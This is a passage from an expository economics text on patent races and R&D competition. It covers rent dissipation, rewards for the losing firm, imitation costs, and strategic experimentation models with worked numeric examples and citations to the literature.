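Economists use "rent dissipation" to mean the waste of a prize in the competition for it, where "rent" is the profit at stake. Doraszelski measures it by comparing the two firms' combined value from racing with what they could have had by acting together. This measure is narrower than a count of all the money spent. In the winner-takes-all row of the table, research and waiting use up 0.39 of the prize, but a single owner would still lose 0.27 that way, so only 0.12 is due to the rivalry.

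He gives no currency in his examples. If the amounts are in billions of dollars, the prize in his winner-takes-all example is $230 million, and racing for it is worth $128 million to the two firms combined. Acting together would be worth $145 million to them, so the race wastes 12% of the attainable value. With free and instant copying, which doubles the total reward, they get $316 million out of a possible $333 million and waste 5%. If the firms instead split the original prize evenly, his equations give a waste of about 7%.

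Doraszelski's main point is that weaker patents change the cause of the waste. At first, the waste comes from too much research, and it shrinks as the loser's reward rises to the racing value. Beyond that point, the waste grows again because firms do too little research. Earlier work had concluded that rival firms generally do too much research, but he shows that this conclusion depended on assuming that the loser gets nothing.

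He suggests two ways to reduce the waste in a race with perfect patents. One is to insure firms partly against losing, for instance by weakening the patent. The other is to "throw money" at all of them. Both make the rewards less unequal, but they affect effort differently.

Suppose that in the worked example an outsider adds 0.2 to both the winner's reward of 1 and the loser's reward of zero. This raises δ from zero to 0.17, but each firm's rate also rises slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71, because a firm that is sure of some payment wants to receive it soon. The waste still falls, from 17% to 9% of the attainable value, because the larger total reward raises the best joint rate from 0.27 to 0.33, closer to the rate the firms choose. To slow the race, the extra money has to go to the loser alone or come out of the winner's share.

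### When buyers also gain from an early discovery

The analysis so far covers only the firms' gains. But most discoveries are worth more than their inventors earn from them, since buyers usually pay less than a product is worth to them and other researchers can use what the firms have learned. Doraszelski cites Mansfield and colleagues' (1977) case studies of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median yearly return was 56% for society and 25% for the firms.

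Say that the firms' prize is still 1 but the discovery is worth B to everyone, including the firms. Repeating the single owner's calculation with B in place of 1 gives the best rate for society:

x² + 0.1x = 0.1B

If B is 2, the best rate is 0.40. The firms will work at that rate if the loser gets 0.24 of their prize, rather than the 0.365 they would choose themselves. This change lowers δ from 0.57 to 0.32, but lowers the firms' joint value only from 0.73 to 0.71.

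Society would gain more from a faster race, but winner-takes-all can make the firms work too hard. It does so at B = 2, where society does slightly better with the split that the firms prefer (1.57 compared with 1.54, out of a possible 1.60). Winner-takes-all is better for society than that split only when B is above about 2.4. It produces the right amount of research when B is about 5.5, and above that the race is too slow even under winner-takes-all. Mansfield's figures suggest a ratio of a little over 2, if one treats the yearly returns as a rough guide to total benefits. That is too close to 2.4 to settle which rule is better in practice, because the threshold depends on the discount rate and the cost of research.

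B can also be smaller than the firms' reward. Doraszelski mentions firms that surround a central invention with a fence of further patents, which may block improvements as well as substitutes. Large collections of patents may also keep new firms out of an industry. If B were 0.7, the best rate would fall to 0.22 and the loser should get 0.42, which is more than the firms would want.

All of this takes the size of the firms' prize as given. An authority that can also choose the size has many ways to produce the same effort. Doraszelski returns to his prize of about $230 million and assumes that this is now the discovery's whole value to society. Each of the following pairs of rewards makes the firms work at the best rate:

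| Winner's reward ($ million) | Loser's reward ($ million) | Each firm's racing value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0 | 27 |
| 158 | 73 | 73 |
| 230 | 188 | 145 |

The middle pair pays out the value of the discovery, apart from rounding, and is the split the firms would choose themselves. The last pair pays out far more than the discovery is worth, so someone else would have to provide the difference. The first pair is the cheapest. Giving the loser nothing does no harm if the winner's reward is too small to provoke an excessive race. With this pair, the firms' expected gain from taking part is much smaller but still positive.

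An outside prize-giver with a limited budget may therefore want winner-takes-all even though the competitors never would. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that giving everything to the winner is optimal only if the prize-giver's budget is small. In its model, the competitor who is ahead has a higher success rate than the one behind, and either may make a risky move to change its position.

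Buyers also care about how the firms share the market. The firms can divide a fixed prize by having one pay the other, while the product stays at a monopoly price. If the loser is allowed to sell a copy, the price falls. In Reinganum's example of free and instant copying, each of two firms gets about 44% of a monopolist's profits, so their combined profits are about 11% lower than a monopolist's.

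For the firms, that loss cancels the benefit of a slower race. With the discount rate and research costs of the worked example, and a monopoly that would otherwise last forever, their joint value is 0.60 if both can sell and 0.61 if the winner takes everything. Buyers in this example are better off when both can sell, because they pay less, even though they wait 3.5 years on average instead of 0.72. Discounted to the start of the race, their gain is 0.66 if both can sell and 0.47 if the winner takes everything.

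## When the second firm must still succeed on its own

In the races considered so far, the loser collected its reward as soon as its rival succeeded. If the loser has to finish its own project first, as Lilly did, the same δ gives it a much lower beaten value.

### From the second reward to the beaten value

Once its rival has succeeded, the beaten firm has nobody left to race. It works alone for a reward of δ instead of 1, so its beaten value, L, is the value of a lone project with that smaller reward. In the worked example, where r is 0.1 a year and research at rate x costs x²/2 a year, the interest on L must equal what the project yields:

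r·L = x(δ − L) − x²/2

The best rate is x = δ − L, the gain from succeeding. Putting this back into the equation gives

x = √(0.01 + 0.2δ) − 0.1 and L = δ − x

If δ is 0.5, the square root is 0.332, so the beaten firm works at a rate of 0.232 and L is 0.268. The earlier equation for two identical firms, 1.5x² − (0.9 − L)x − 0.1 = 0, then gives a rate of 0.544 before the first success.

| δ | Beaten value L | Racing value V | Each firm's rate before the first success | Loser's rate afterwards | Loser's expected further wait (years) |
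|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | never succeeds |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.8 |

A lone firm's project is worth 0.64 at the full reward and 0.27 at half of it. Halving the reward cuts the value by 58%, more than half, because research doesn't get cheaper when the reward shrinks. If the beaten firm kept working at 0.36, its project would be worth only 0.25. Slowing down to 0.23 saves money and raises the value to 0.27, but adds a year and a half to the expected wait. Waiting and research together use up 46% of the half reward, compared with 36% of the full one. The effect is strongest for small rewards. At a tenth of the reward, the project is worth only 4% as much as at the full reward.

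A firm also slows down sharply once its rival has succeeded. At δ = 0.5, success brings the firm an extra 0.54 if the rival has not yet succeeded, but only 0.23 if it has. The firm's research spending falls by more than 80%, from 0.148 to 0.027 a year.

The second firm never stops completely in this example, because a very small research effort costs almost nothing. Real laboratories, however, have fixed running costs. If keeping the laboratory open cost another 0.02 a year, the firm would give up when δ was below 0.2. A good alternative use for its researchers would raise that threshold.

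At δ = 1, the firms don't affect each other. The firm that loses the race still faces the same project and reward, so each firm works at the lone firm's rate of 0.36 throughout. The reaction threshold is therefore 1, compared with 0.64 when the loser is paid at once. Such a race becomes a waiting game only if second place pays more than first, or if the first success makes the loser's task easier or more promising.

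### Shared markets, cheap copies and encouraging news

So far the winner has kept its full reward after the second success, but in most markets a second product takes customers from the first. Suppose each of two sellers earns 44% of a monopolist's profits, as in Reinganum's example. The beaten firm then works at a rate of 0.21 for a reward of 0.44, and when it succeeds, the winner's income falls to the same 44%. The winner's prospects at the moment of the first success are therefore worth 0.62 rather than 1.

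This raises δ to 0.72, because the first reward has shrunk, but it doesn't make the firms richer. Each has a racing value of 0.30, about the same as if the winner took everything. Each works at a rate of 0.32 before the first success, compared with 0.56 if the leader's income were safe. A high δ can therefore result from either a large second reward or a small first one.

Copying may also cost less than discovering. Let k be the cost of research for the beaten firm as a fraction of what the same rate would have cost before the first success. Setting L equal to 0.64, the value of the project to a lone firm, shows where the waiting game begins:

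δ = 0.64 + 0.36·√k

With k = 1 this gives a threshold of 1, and with free copying it gives 0.64, the same as when the loser is paid at once. If copying costs a quarter as much as discovering, the threshold is 0.82. At δ = 1, the beaten firm would then work at a rate of 0.80 and have a value of 0.80, while its value during the race is only 0.71. Each firm would therefore rather see its rival succeed than keep racing, and works at a rate of 0.29 instead of a lone firm's 0.36. At δ = 0.5, copying at the same cost slows the firms only from 0.54 to 0.49, and they still race.

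The cost of copying varies even within one industry. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, contrast ordinary drugs with vaccines. A rival can copy an ordinary drug cheaply unless a patent prevents it. Vaccines come from living micro-organisms, and a rival can't work out the production process by examining the product. The rival also has to run its own clinical trials.

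Finally, a rival's success shows that the discovery is possible. Suppose both firms at first see an even chance that the product can't be made. The project is worth at most 0.64 to a firm if the product can be made and nothing if it can't, so it is worth at most 0.32 while the firm doesn't know. A rival's success removes the doubt. If δ is above 0.57, the beaten firm's project is then worth more than 0.32, so the firm gains from losing even though second place pays less than first and copying is no cheaper.

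Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar find that firms delay their own experiments when they can copy each other's visible successes, and that patents reduce the delay. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues describe a related model by Hoppe in which the second firm adopts a technology only if the first firm's experience shows that it is profitable. When success is unlikely, each firm waits for the other to try first.

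### Rushing to be first or waiting to be second

Dasgupta (1988), in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*, treated these two kinds of contest together. Katz and Shapiro (1987) had analysed a similar case in which a follower can imitate as soon as the leader has invested, so being second can be better than being first.

Copying usually costs something. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) calculates how much copying must cost before firms rush instead of wait. In the model, a firm that pays for development is certain to get its product, and gets it immediately. The uncertainty is about the market, whose growth fluctuates around an average rate. The first firm to enter pays I and earns monopoly profits until the second firm enters. The second firm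 pays K, and from then on both earn the same, lower profit. Each firm decides only how large the market must be before it enters.

In an example calculated from their formulas, development costs $100 million, the discount rate is 10% a year, and the market grows steadily by 5% a year. Each of two sellers again earns 44% of a monopolist's profits. A lone firm would enter when its profit reached $10 million a year, the interest on $100 million, because entering earlier would cost it more in interest than it earned. After the first entry, the second firm applies the same rule to its own profit and cost, K.

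A higher K keeps the second firm out for longer, so it makes first place more valuable and second place less valuable. If the first firm enters at the lone firm's date, the two positions are equally good when K is $69 million. The general formula for this critical cost, with m standing for a monopolist's profit divided by the profit of each of two sellers, is

K = I·[βm − (β − 1)]^(1/(β − 1)) / m^(β/(β − 1))

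In a market that grows without fluctuating, β is the discount rate divided by the growth rate. This ratio is 2 in the example, so the formula reduces to I·(2m − 1)/m². Fluctuations lower β.

| Cost of imitation ($ million) | First product, compared with a lone firm's date | Second product | Value to each firm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 years later (median) | immediately after the first | 20 |
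| 50 | 24 years later (median) | immediately after the first | 20 |
| 69 | same date | 9 years after the first | 29 |
| 100 | 9 years earlier | 25 years after the first | 20 |
| Prohibitive | 14 years earlier | never | 0 |

The values are those on the date when a lone firm would enter. Above $69 million, each firm wants to enter just before its rival, so the first entry moves earlier until leading is worth no more than following. If imitation is impossible, the race is winner-takes-all, and the winner enters so early that its profits only just cover the cost of development.

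Below $69 million, the firms fight a war of attrition, a contest in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. When K is below about $62 million, neither enters until the market is large enough for each of two sellers to earn $10 million a year. That is already 16 years after the lone firm's date. From then on, another year's delay costs a firm that year's profit, less the interest it saves on I. In return, the firm has a chance of saving I − K if its rival enters first. In equilibrium each firm picks its date at random, and the two sides balance if the rival's chance of entering per year is

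(one seller's yearly profit − r·I)/(I − K)

At a profit of $15 million, this chance is 5% a year if copying is free and 10% if it costs $50 million. Cheaper copying therefore prolongs the stand-off, and the firms lose the savings by waiting longer. In the table, free copying makes them no better off than copying that costs $50 million.

The critical cost is always below I because the follower's savings have to make up for the monopoly profits it misses. Firms may therefore still rush to be first even when copying is cheaper than inventing. Faster growth and larger fluctuations raise the critical cost because they make waiting more attractive. If the market grew by 2.5% a year instead of 5%, firms would wait only if imitation cost less than $62 million. Fiercer competition between the two products lowers the critical cost because a period as the only seller is then worth more.

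The kind of contest can also change as a market develops. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023), the second firm has a cost advantage, and the firms compete to enter first at some levels of demand but wait to enter second at others.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) finds that firms may delay even in a winner-takes-all race, so delay alone doesn't prove that second place pays well. In the model, firms choose when to start research on a patent whose value fluctuates. If starting would make the rival start at once, a firm gains little from moving first. Both firms may then wait longer than a lone firm would, and start together.

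### How costly imitation should be

Billette de Villemeur and colleagues show that the two firms together do best at the critical cost of imitation, where they neither rush nor wait. Buyers would benefit from an earlier first product. In the example, if demand falls linearly with price, the combined gain of buyers and firms is below $119 million when imitation costs less than $62 million. It is $207 million at the critical cost of $69 million, peaks at $230 million when imitation costs about $88 million, and is $200 million if imitation is impossible.

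In this example, an authority that controls K, for instance through the breadth of patents, should therefore make firms race but still let the second firm in eventually. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues prove that free imitation is never best in their model. When the cost K is below a certain level, $62 million in the example, raising it speeds up both products and so benefits buyers without making the firms worse off.

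They also show that a rush is best if the second firm gains more by entering than society does, and if growth and fluctuations are low enough. The first condition is common because part of the second firm's profit comes from the leader's customers. With the same demand, a discount rate of 10% and no fluctuations, growth below 3.9% a year is low enough, and below 3.4% it is best to prevent imitation altogether. These conditions aren't necessary, since a rush is also best in the example, where growth is 5%. But if buyers gain almost nothing from the first product until a second one brings down its price, the best cost of imitation is low enough to cause some waiting.

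Firms can influence K too. A leader may make its product hard to take apart or file more patents around it. In a rush, this lowers the profits both firms can expect before the contest starts, because the hope of a better-protected lead only makes them enter earlier. Both would gain by agreeing beforehand on an open standard. Licensing can also help. If the leader sells its know-how to the follower, the follower avoids repeating part of the work and the leader collects a fee. The fee makes first place more attractive, so the first product also arrives sooner.

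### When a small lead ends the race

The calculations so far assume that the firms start at the same point. In the race where Fudenberg and colleagues found that a tiny head start decides the outcome, the follower drops out even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

Suppose a firm must spend five years building a laboratory before it has any chance of success. After that, its success rate is 0.5 a year. The project costs 0.08 a year throughout, the winner receives 1, the loser receives nothing, and the discount rate r is 0.1 a year. At the start, the project is worth 0.11 to a lone firm. If two firms start together and both stay in until one succeeds, each expects to lose 0.08.

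Most of the expense comes early, so after a certain point in construction, staying in is profitable even if the rival also stays. The leader reaches this point first. From then on nothing can drive it out, and a follower who has not yet reached the point will lose money by continuing, so the follower must leave by then. Just before that date, the leader gains by staying because it will soon be alone. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the start, so the follower never spends anything.

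In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the loser gets nothing. A second reward weakens their result because the follower can be paid without winning. In the example, a follower who is only just behind stays in if δ is above 0.52, since the market then supports both firms. It can start up to four months behind the leader and still stay in at δ = 0.6, and up to about sixteen months behind at δ = 0.7. A beaten firm that has already finished its laboratory continues whenever δ is above 0.16, because it only has to cover the running costs. A reward that would keep a firm going after defeat may therefore be far too small to get it to join the race from behind.

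A small lead also matters less if the follower can overtake. In one model by Fudenberg and colleagues, research has two stages, such as a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. A less experienced firm may, by luck, finish the first stage before its rival. It then becomes the favourite, and the rival may have to drop out. Depending on costs and success rates, the follower may drop out at the start, stay for a limited time, or stay until the end.

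Secrecy can have a similar effect. In another model, each firm needs a fixed number of steps to finish, and can take one step per period at low cost or two at more than twice that cost. Neither sees the other's current choice. A firm that is one step behind may take two steps, hoping the leader takes only one, while a firm two steps behind gives up. The faster the firms can observe each other, the smaller the lead that makes the follower quit.

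A larger first prize makes firms that are level or one step apart compete harder or for longer, but it doesn't bring back a follower who is two steps behind. A second reward could, because the follower could finish at the cheap pace and collect δ times the prize. This is worthwhile if the reward exceeds the cost of the remaining steps, and the follower would then keep working without threatening the leader.

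### Followers who catch up

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion for followers. This is the model behind the simulations that Gilbert describes, and in it current research, u, and accumulated knowledge, z, both count:

success rate = λu + γz^ψ

λ and γ set how much current and past work matter. If ψ is 1, each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the success rate, and if ψ is 2, later units add more than earlier ones. Knowledge may also fade, for instance when researchers leave. The model has no exact solution, so he solved it numerically for 1,458 combinations of costs, rewards and other conditions.

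Whenever ψ was 1, the firm with less knowledge (the follower) spent more on research. This extra spending narrows the gap, but usually too late to make the follower the likelier winner. In one example, the leader starts with 1.5 times the knowledge level at which both firms would eventually settle, and the follower starts with none. The follower spends more throughout but wins only 28% of the time.

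The pattern is less reliable when ψ is 2. A firm that already knows a lot then gains more from further knowledge, which gives the leader a reason to keep spending. The follower may spend less than the leader at first and start to catch up only after it has built up enough knowledge. It outspent the leader at every stage in only 13% of these cases.

Costs largely explain why this race differs from the one that ends once a firm has a small lead. Doraszelski's follower can always do a little research for almost nothing, while the follower in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues must either pay the full cost or leave. A follower is therefore more likely to persist where it can run a small project cheaply than where it has to maintain an expensive laboratory.

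In this model too, a larger reward for the loser makes both firms spend less. If the loser gets as much as the winner, a rival's growing knowledge no longer makes a firm worse off, because it means both firms are paid sooner.

However, Doraszelski gives every loser the same reward, whatever it knows. If a beaten firm has to finish its own project, its knowledge keeps some of its value after defeat. In the laboratory example, a beaten firm whose laboratory is ready has a value of 0.28 at δ = 0.5, while one that hasn't started building would do better to stay out. This gives a firm a further reason to invest early, because the work that improves its chance of winning also leaves it better off if it loses.

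## Races to a discovery that may be impossible, with a safe project open to all

Competitors who see each other's results learn from a rival's failures as well as its success, without having paid for the research. Each failure makes it a little more likely that the discovery can't be made and that everybody should return to safer work.

Most later work on this problem builds on the model in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004). (A "bandit" is a slot machine with unknown odds.) Each researcher divides their time between a safe project with a known income and a risky project. The risky project is either good for everyone and succeeds at random times, or bad for everyone and never succeeds. In one of their examples, health authorities decide how many patients should get a new drug that may be little better than a placebo.

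### The belief at which a lone researcher stops

Let p be the researchers' belief that the risky project is good, and λ the success rate of one laboratory working on a good project full time. If K laboratories work on it for a short time dt without success, Bayes's rule gives the new belief:

p(1 − Kλ·dt) / [1 − p + p(1 − Kλ·dt)]

The numerator is the probability that the project is good but hasn't succeeded yet, and the denominator is the total probability of seeing no success. The belief therefore falls by Kλp(1 − p)·dt. The odds, p/(1 − p), are easier to follow because they shrink at the steady rate Kλ. If λ is 0.5 a year, a belief of 50% falls to 38% after one laboratory has worked for a year without success, and to 27% after another year. A single success raises the belief to 100%, since a bad project never succeeds.

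Suppose the safe project earns a laboratory s = $1 million a year. A good risky project pays $4 million per success, and a laboratory succeeds every two years on average, so it earns g = $2 million a year. The discount rate, r, is 0.1. A laboratory that cared only about its current income would leave the risky project once p, the probability that the project is good, fell below s/g, or 50%.

A laboratory that looks ahead continues for longer, because a success would also tell it that the project is good. Working on the risky project for a short time costs it s − gp in income per unit of time. With a chance of λp per unit of time, it succeeds and can then earn g instead of s for ever, a gain worth (g − s)/r. It stops when the two are equal:

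s − gp = λp(g − s)/r

In the example, this happens at a belief of one in seven, or 14%. A lone laboratory that started at 50% would give up after 3.6 years without success.

If one owner runs N laboratories, each success benefits all of them, so the right-hand side is N times as large. The stopping belief is then

p = r·s / [(r + Nλ)(g − s) + r·s]

With two laboratories, this is one in twelve, or 8%. Starting from 50%, both should work full time on the risky project for 2.4 years before giving up.

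### Why teams stop too early

Two laboratories with separate owners stop much sooner if they see each other's results. Keller and colleagues find that when both follow the same strategy, they end risky research once their belief that the discovery is possible falls to 14%, the same point at which a lone laboratory would stop. Each counts only its own gain from a success and ignores what the other would learn.

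A laboratory has no reason to carry on longer to persuade the other to rejoin. Only a success would persuade the other, and after a success the first laboratory already knows that the project is good, so it has nothing more to learn from the other's work.

The laboratories also cut back on the risky project long before they stop. By the model's equations, each works on it full time only while the belief is above 40%. If the belief starts at 50%, it falls to 40% after five months. At 30%, each laboratory spends 22% of its time on the risky project while it waits for the other's results.

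At the start, a lone laboratory's prospects are worth as much as a steady income of $1.29 million a year. Two laboratories could each have the equivalent of $1.36 million a year if they cooperated, but each gets $1.315 million if they act separately. Acting separately, they gain only about a third of what they could from having each other's results.

Taking turns can speed up the work. But if the laboratories swap roles only a finite number of times, one of them has to do the last stretch of risky research, and it stops at 14%. With infinitely many swaps, each for a smaller amount of work, the laboratories could bring the total close to the efficient amount, but they would still work too slowly.

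*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) examines whether the threat of a worse future could deter laboratories from shirking. When a single success proves that the discovery is possible, such threats can keep everyone working at full intensity until their belief that it is possible falls to the level at which a lone researcher would stop, but not beyond that point.

Differences between the laboratories change who does the work. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) give one laboratory better technology for the risky project. They find that every equilibrium has the same total amount of risky research, but some settle the question faster than others. If the difference in technology is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each laboratory works on the risky project until the belief reaches its own cutoff. In *Strategic experimentation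 with asymmetric safe options*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) let the safe incomes differ instead. In the equilibrium with simple cutoffs, the laboratory with the higher safe income does less risky research. Das, Klein and Schmid suggest this as a reason new technologies often come from startups.

### What the loser should receive

In these models, a rival's success is good news for everyone. Nicholas Wu, in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, gives the winner and the losers different rewards, so that a success can also harm the losers. The first success ends the research. Each loser receives a single payment R_l and an income of π_l a year from then on, while the safe project pays π_s a year. Wu proves that the competitors do what is best for them as a group if and only if

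(π_s − π_l)/r = R_l

The left-hand side is the present value of the yearly income that the loser gives up because of the discovery, and the single payment must exactly replace it. This means the beaten value, L, must equal π_s/r, the value of working on the safe project forever.

At the moment when research should stop, the reaction threshold is π_s/r, the racing value of a laboratory about to return to the safe project. If losing pays more than that, each laboratory would like the other to do the final research, and both slow down too soon. If losing pays less, a laboratory has an extra reason to continue, because its failures make the rival more pessimistic and the rival gives up sooner, which removes the threat of losing to it.

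When the discovery was certain to be possible, the best reward for the loser was the racing value throughout the race, because firms could always spend a little more to go faster. Here each laboratory has a fixed capacity. Both should work on the project full time as long as it looks promising, and they do if L equals π_s/r. The reward therefore only has to make them stop at the right time.

In the laboratory example, the discovery is worth $44 million. The winner collects $4 million for the first success, and then each laboratory earns $2 million a year, which is worth $20 million. In total, the winner gets $24 million and the loser $20 million, while the safe project is worth $10 million to each. The table shows what happens if the laboratories divide the $44 million differently, when they initially believe there is a 50% chance that the discovery is possible.

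| Winner and loser receive ($ million) | δ | Belief at which research stops | Laboratory-years without success | Chance of abandoning a good project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 and 0 | 0 | 4.5–5.9% | 5.5–6.1 | 5–6% |
| 34 and 10 | 0.29 | 8.3% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 24 and 20 | 0.83 | 14% | 3.6 | 17% |
| 22 and 22 | 1 | 17% | 3.2 | 20% |

The best split is 34 to 10. The first row gives a range because each laboratory keeps going longer if it expects the other to. In the last two rows, the work slows so much that the laboratories approach the stopping belief but never reach it.

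An equal split always gives the loser too much. The discovery is worth more to the group than all their safe projects combined, so an equal share of it is worth more than one safe project. Giving the loser nothing is too little whenever the safe project has any value.

The winner's reward does not appear in Wu's condition. An extra $10 million for the winner makes the laboratories more persistent, but it also makes their persistence more valuable to the group. If the loser receives $10 million, the winner's extra reward lowers both the belief at which the laboratories stop and the belief at which they should stop from 8.3% to 5.9%. Adding competitors doesn't change the condition either, although it makes the inefficiency worse if the condition fails.

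Under "winner-takes-all" in the first row, the loser misses out on the prize and also loses the income from its safe project. If it could return to that project and earn as much as before, π_l would equal π_s and the condition would hold without any payment. Giving the whole prize to the winner is therefore efficient for the competitors, provided that the loser loses nothing except the prize.

*Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) reaches a partly similar result for a two-stage winner-takes-all race. When the product's value is fairly low, firms stop at the efficient time but may do too much research before then.

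In one of Wu's examples, a new drug takes sales from the losers' existing drugs. A regulator can correct the race by making the winner compensate each loser for its lost sales, a payment Wu calls a "participation trophy". The regulator doesn't need to know when the research began or how hard anyone worked, and the payment still works if the firms hide their effort from each other.

Sometimes the loser should pay the winner. If several people are fishing in a lake that may be empty, everyone learns from the first catch that there are fish, so each person would rather someone else kept trying. Wu suggests a betting pool that goes to whoever catches the first fish. Similarly, in the laboratory example, the loser would give the winner $10 million of its $20 million.

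Collaborators may not know, or may not want to say, which of them made the discovery. Wu shows that they can divide part of the reward according to how much each was working when the discovery was made. The two laboratories could each receive a guaranteed $10 million and divide the other $24 million by this rule. Since both would be working full time, each would get $22 million, the same as under an equal split. A laboratory that had stopped working would get only $10 million.

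These contracts fail if one competitor is more productive than another, because the less productive one should leave the risky project earlier. A single split between firms with unequal costs also fails.

### Unequal firms and the strength of patents

Das and Klein study two firms racing to make a discovery. The winner gets a share α of a fixed prize, and the loser gets 1 − α. Each firm can use an established method, with a known success rate λ₀, or an innovative method that may be useless. The firms may differ in their ability to use the innovative method. If it is good, the stronger firm succeeds with it at rate λ₁ and the weaker firm at a lower rate λ₂, both higher than λ₀. Because the safe, established method can also lead to the discovery, neither firm leaves the race.

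If the firms are equally good at using the innovative method, the split of the prize makes no difference. Both switch to the established method when their belief that the innovative method can work falls to λ₀/λ₁, where the two methods offer the same chance of success. A firm then gains nothing by discouraging its rival, since the rival is equally likely to succeed with either method.

Suppose the firms are unequal, with λ₀ at 0.2 a year, λ₁ at 0.8, λ₂ at 0.4 and r at 0.1. The stronger firm abandons the innovative method when the belief falls to 25%, whatever the patent protection. The weaker firm has a better immediate chance of success with the innovative method at any belief above 50%. But if the weaker firm tries this method and fails, the stronger firm abandons the method sooner. That hurts the weaker firm if it would share in the stronger firm's success, and helps it if the winner takes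 everything.

| Winner's share α | δ | Belief at which the weaker firm switches | Expected wait from a belief of 80% (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 74% | 1.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 50% | 1.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 43% | 1.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 42% | 1.65 |

With no patent protection (α = 0.5), the firms behave as a cartel would. Any protection makes the weaker firm stay with the innovative method longer than a cartel would want, and most of the change comes from the first small increase in α. When α = (r + λ₀)/(r + 2λ₀), which is 0.6 in the example, the weaker firm bases its choice of method on its own immediate chance of success. It leaves the innovative method earlier than this if α is lower, and later if α is higher.

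This turning point is at δ = λ₀/(r + λ₀). The loser's share then equals what the weaker firm could expect from the established method if it had no rival, so the stronger firm's success neither helps nor harms it. The turning point is therefore the reaction threshold again.

Das and Klein also conclude that the expected wait for a discovery is shortest at the turning point, and they repeat it in the version published in 2024. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their model. Neither method has a direct cost and the prize is fixed, so a cartel can gain only by making the discovery sooner. Firms that split the prize equally do exactly what a cartel would. In the example, the wait is shorter with an equal split than at the turning point. Switching at 50% gives the weaker firm the best chance of success at every moment, but this does not account for how its failures affect the stronger firm.

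Das and Klein suggest that excessive patent protection might help explain falling productivity in drug research. But full protection delays the discovery in the example by only about three weeks compared with an equal split, and moderate protection has no advantage over none.

They also describe a model by Wong in which each firm has its own risky technology, and one firm's technology may work even if the other's doesn't. Firms can only continue or leave for good. If one firm starts out more optimistic than the other, a winner-takes-all race leads to too much research, and weaker protection can raise the firms' joint payoff. But no level of protection is ideal, because either the pessimist leaves too late or the optimist leaves too soon.

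### Results that arrive late

In the models so far, everyone sees the result of each attempt immediately. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) considers experiments that take time to produce a result. Investors arrive one after another, each decides once how much to invest, and only the first success earns the prize. Without a delay, everyone invests fully until the belief reaches a threshold, and then investment stops for good. A single agency funding all the research would do the same.

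When results arrive with a delay, an experiment that someone else has already started may win. An investor's chance of success therefore depends on the believed probability that the discovery is possible, multiplied by e^(−λq), where q is the amount of earlier investment still awaiting results.

Suppose the prize is 1, the success rate is 0.5, research costs 0.1 per unit of investment, the discount rate is 0.1 and results arrive after two years. Investing is worthwhile if there is more than a 24% chance that the discovery is possible and pending research has not already made it. An investor who thinks there is a 50% chance that the discovery is possible would go ahead if no results were pending. If two years of full investment were pending, that combined chance would be 18% and the investor would stay out.

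When those experiments fail, investors become less confident that the discovery is possible, but the risk of being beaten also falls. A later investor may then go ahead despite being more pessimistic. If the delay is long enough, investment stops and starts several times. Total investment is the same as a funding agency would choose, but the timing is worse because each investor has only one opportunity and ignores the agency's option of waiting.

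Klein and colleagues illustrate this with the search for planets outside the solar system. When Didier Queloz began his doctorate in 1992, a decade of failures had lowered hopes of finding one but also discouraged many competitors. He and Michel Mayor announced their discovery in 1995.

### Why firms hide dead ends

Competitors can also keep their failures secret. Akcigit and Liu (2011), in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, describe how a drug company may test 5,000 to 10,000 compounds to find about 250 for animal tests and five for human trials. The rejected compounds go into the company's private database, so a rival may spend years testing the same ones.

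*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research. The first result on that line is either a success or proof that it is a dead end. Each firm can also move to a safe line, which has a smaller but certain prize. Both can work on the safe line at once, whereas in Thomas's model only one competitor can hold the safe option. On each line, the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Successes are public, but neither firm can see whether the other has reached a dead end or which line it is working on.

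In their drug example, the risky line has a one-in-six chance of being good and pays $1.4 billion if it is. The safe line pays $87 million. Research on either line costs an average of $63 million per result, so the safe line's prize is $24 million after costs. The stronger firm takes about 15 months on average to get a result, and the weaker firm takes about 38.

The two firms would do best as a pair if both worked on the risky line until one had a result and shared it immediately, and both then moved to the safe line. But a firm that finds a dead end can quietly move to the safe line and work there without a rival for a while. By Akcigit and Liu's formulas, the weaker firm's prospects on the safe line are worth $6.6 million if it reveals the dead end and up to $11.1 million if it hides it. The stronger firm's are worth $16.4 million and up to $20.8 million.

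Each firm knows that its rival would hide a dead end, so it becomes suspicious when it hears nothing. The rival may still be working on the risky line, or it may have found a dead end and left. After t months of silence, a firm that started with a belief of p₀ in the risky line has a belief of

p₀ / [1 + (1 − p₀)λt]

where λ is the rival's success rate. The firm's own lack of results tells it nothing, because successes and dead ends take equally long to find in this model. Its pessimism comes entirely from the rival's silence.

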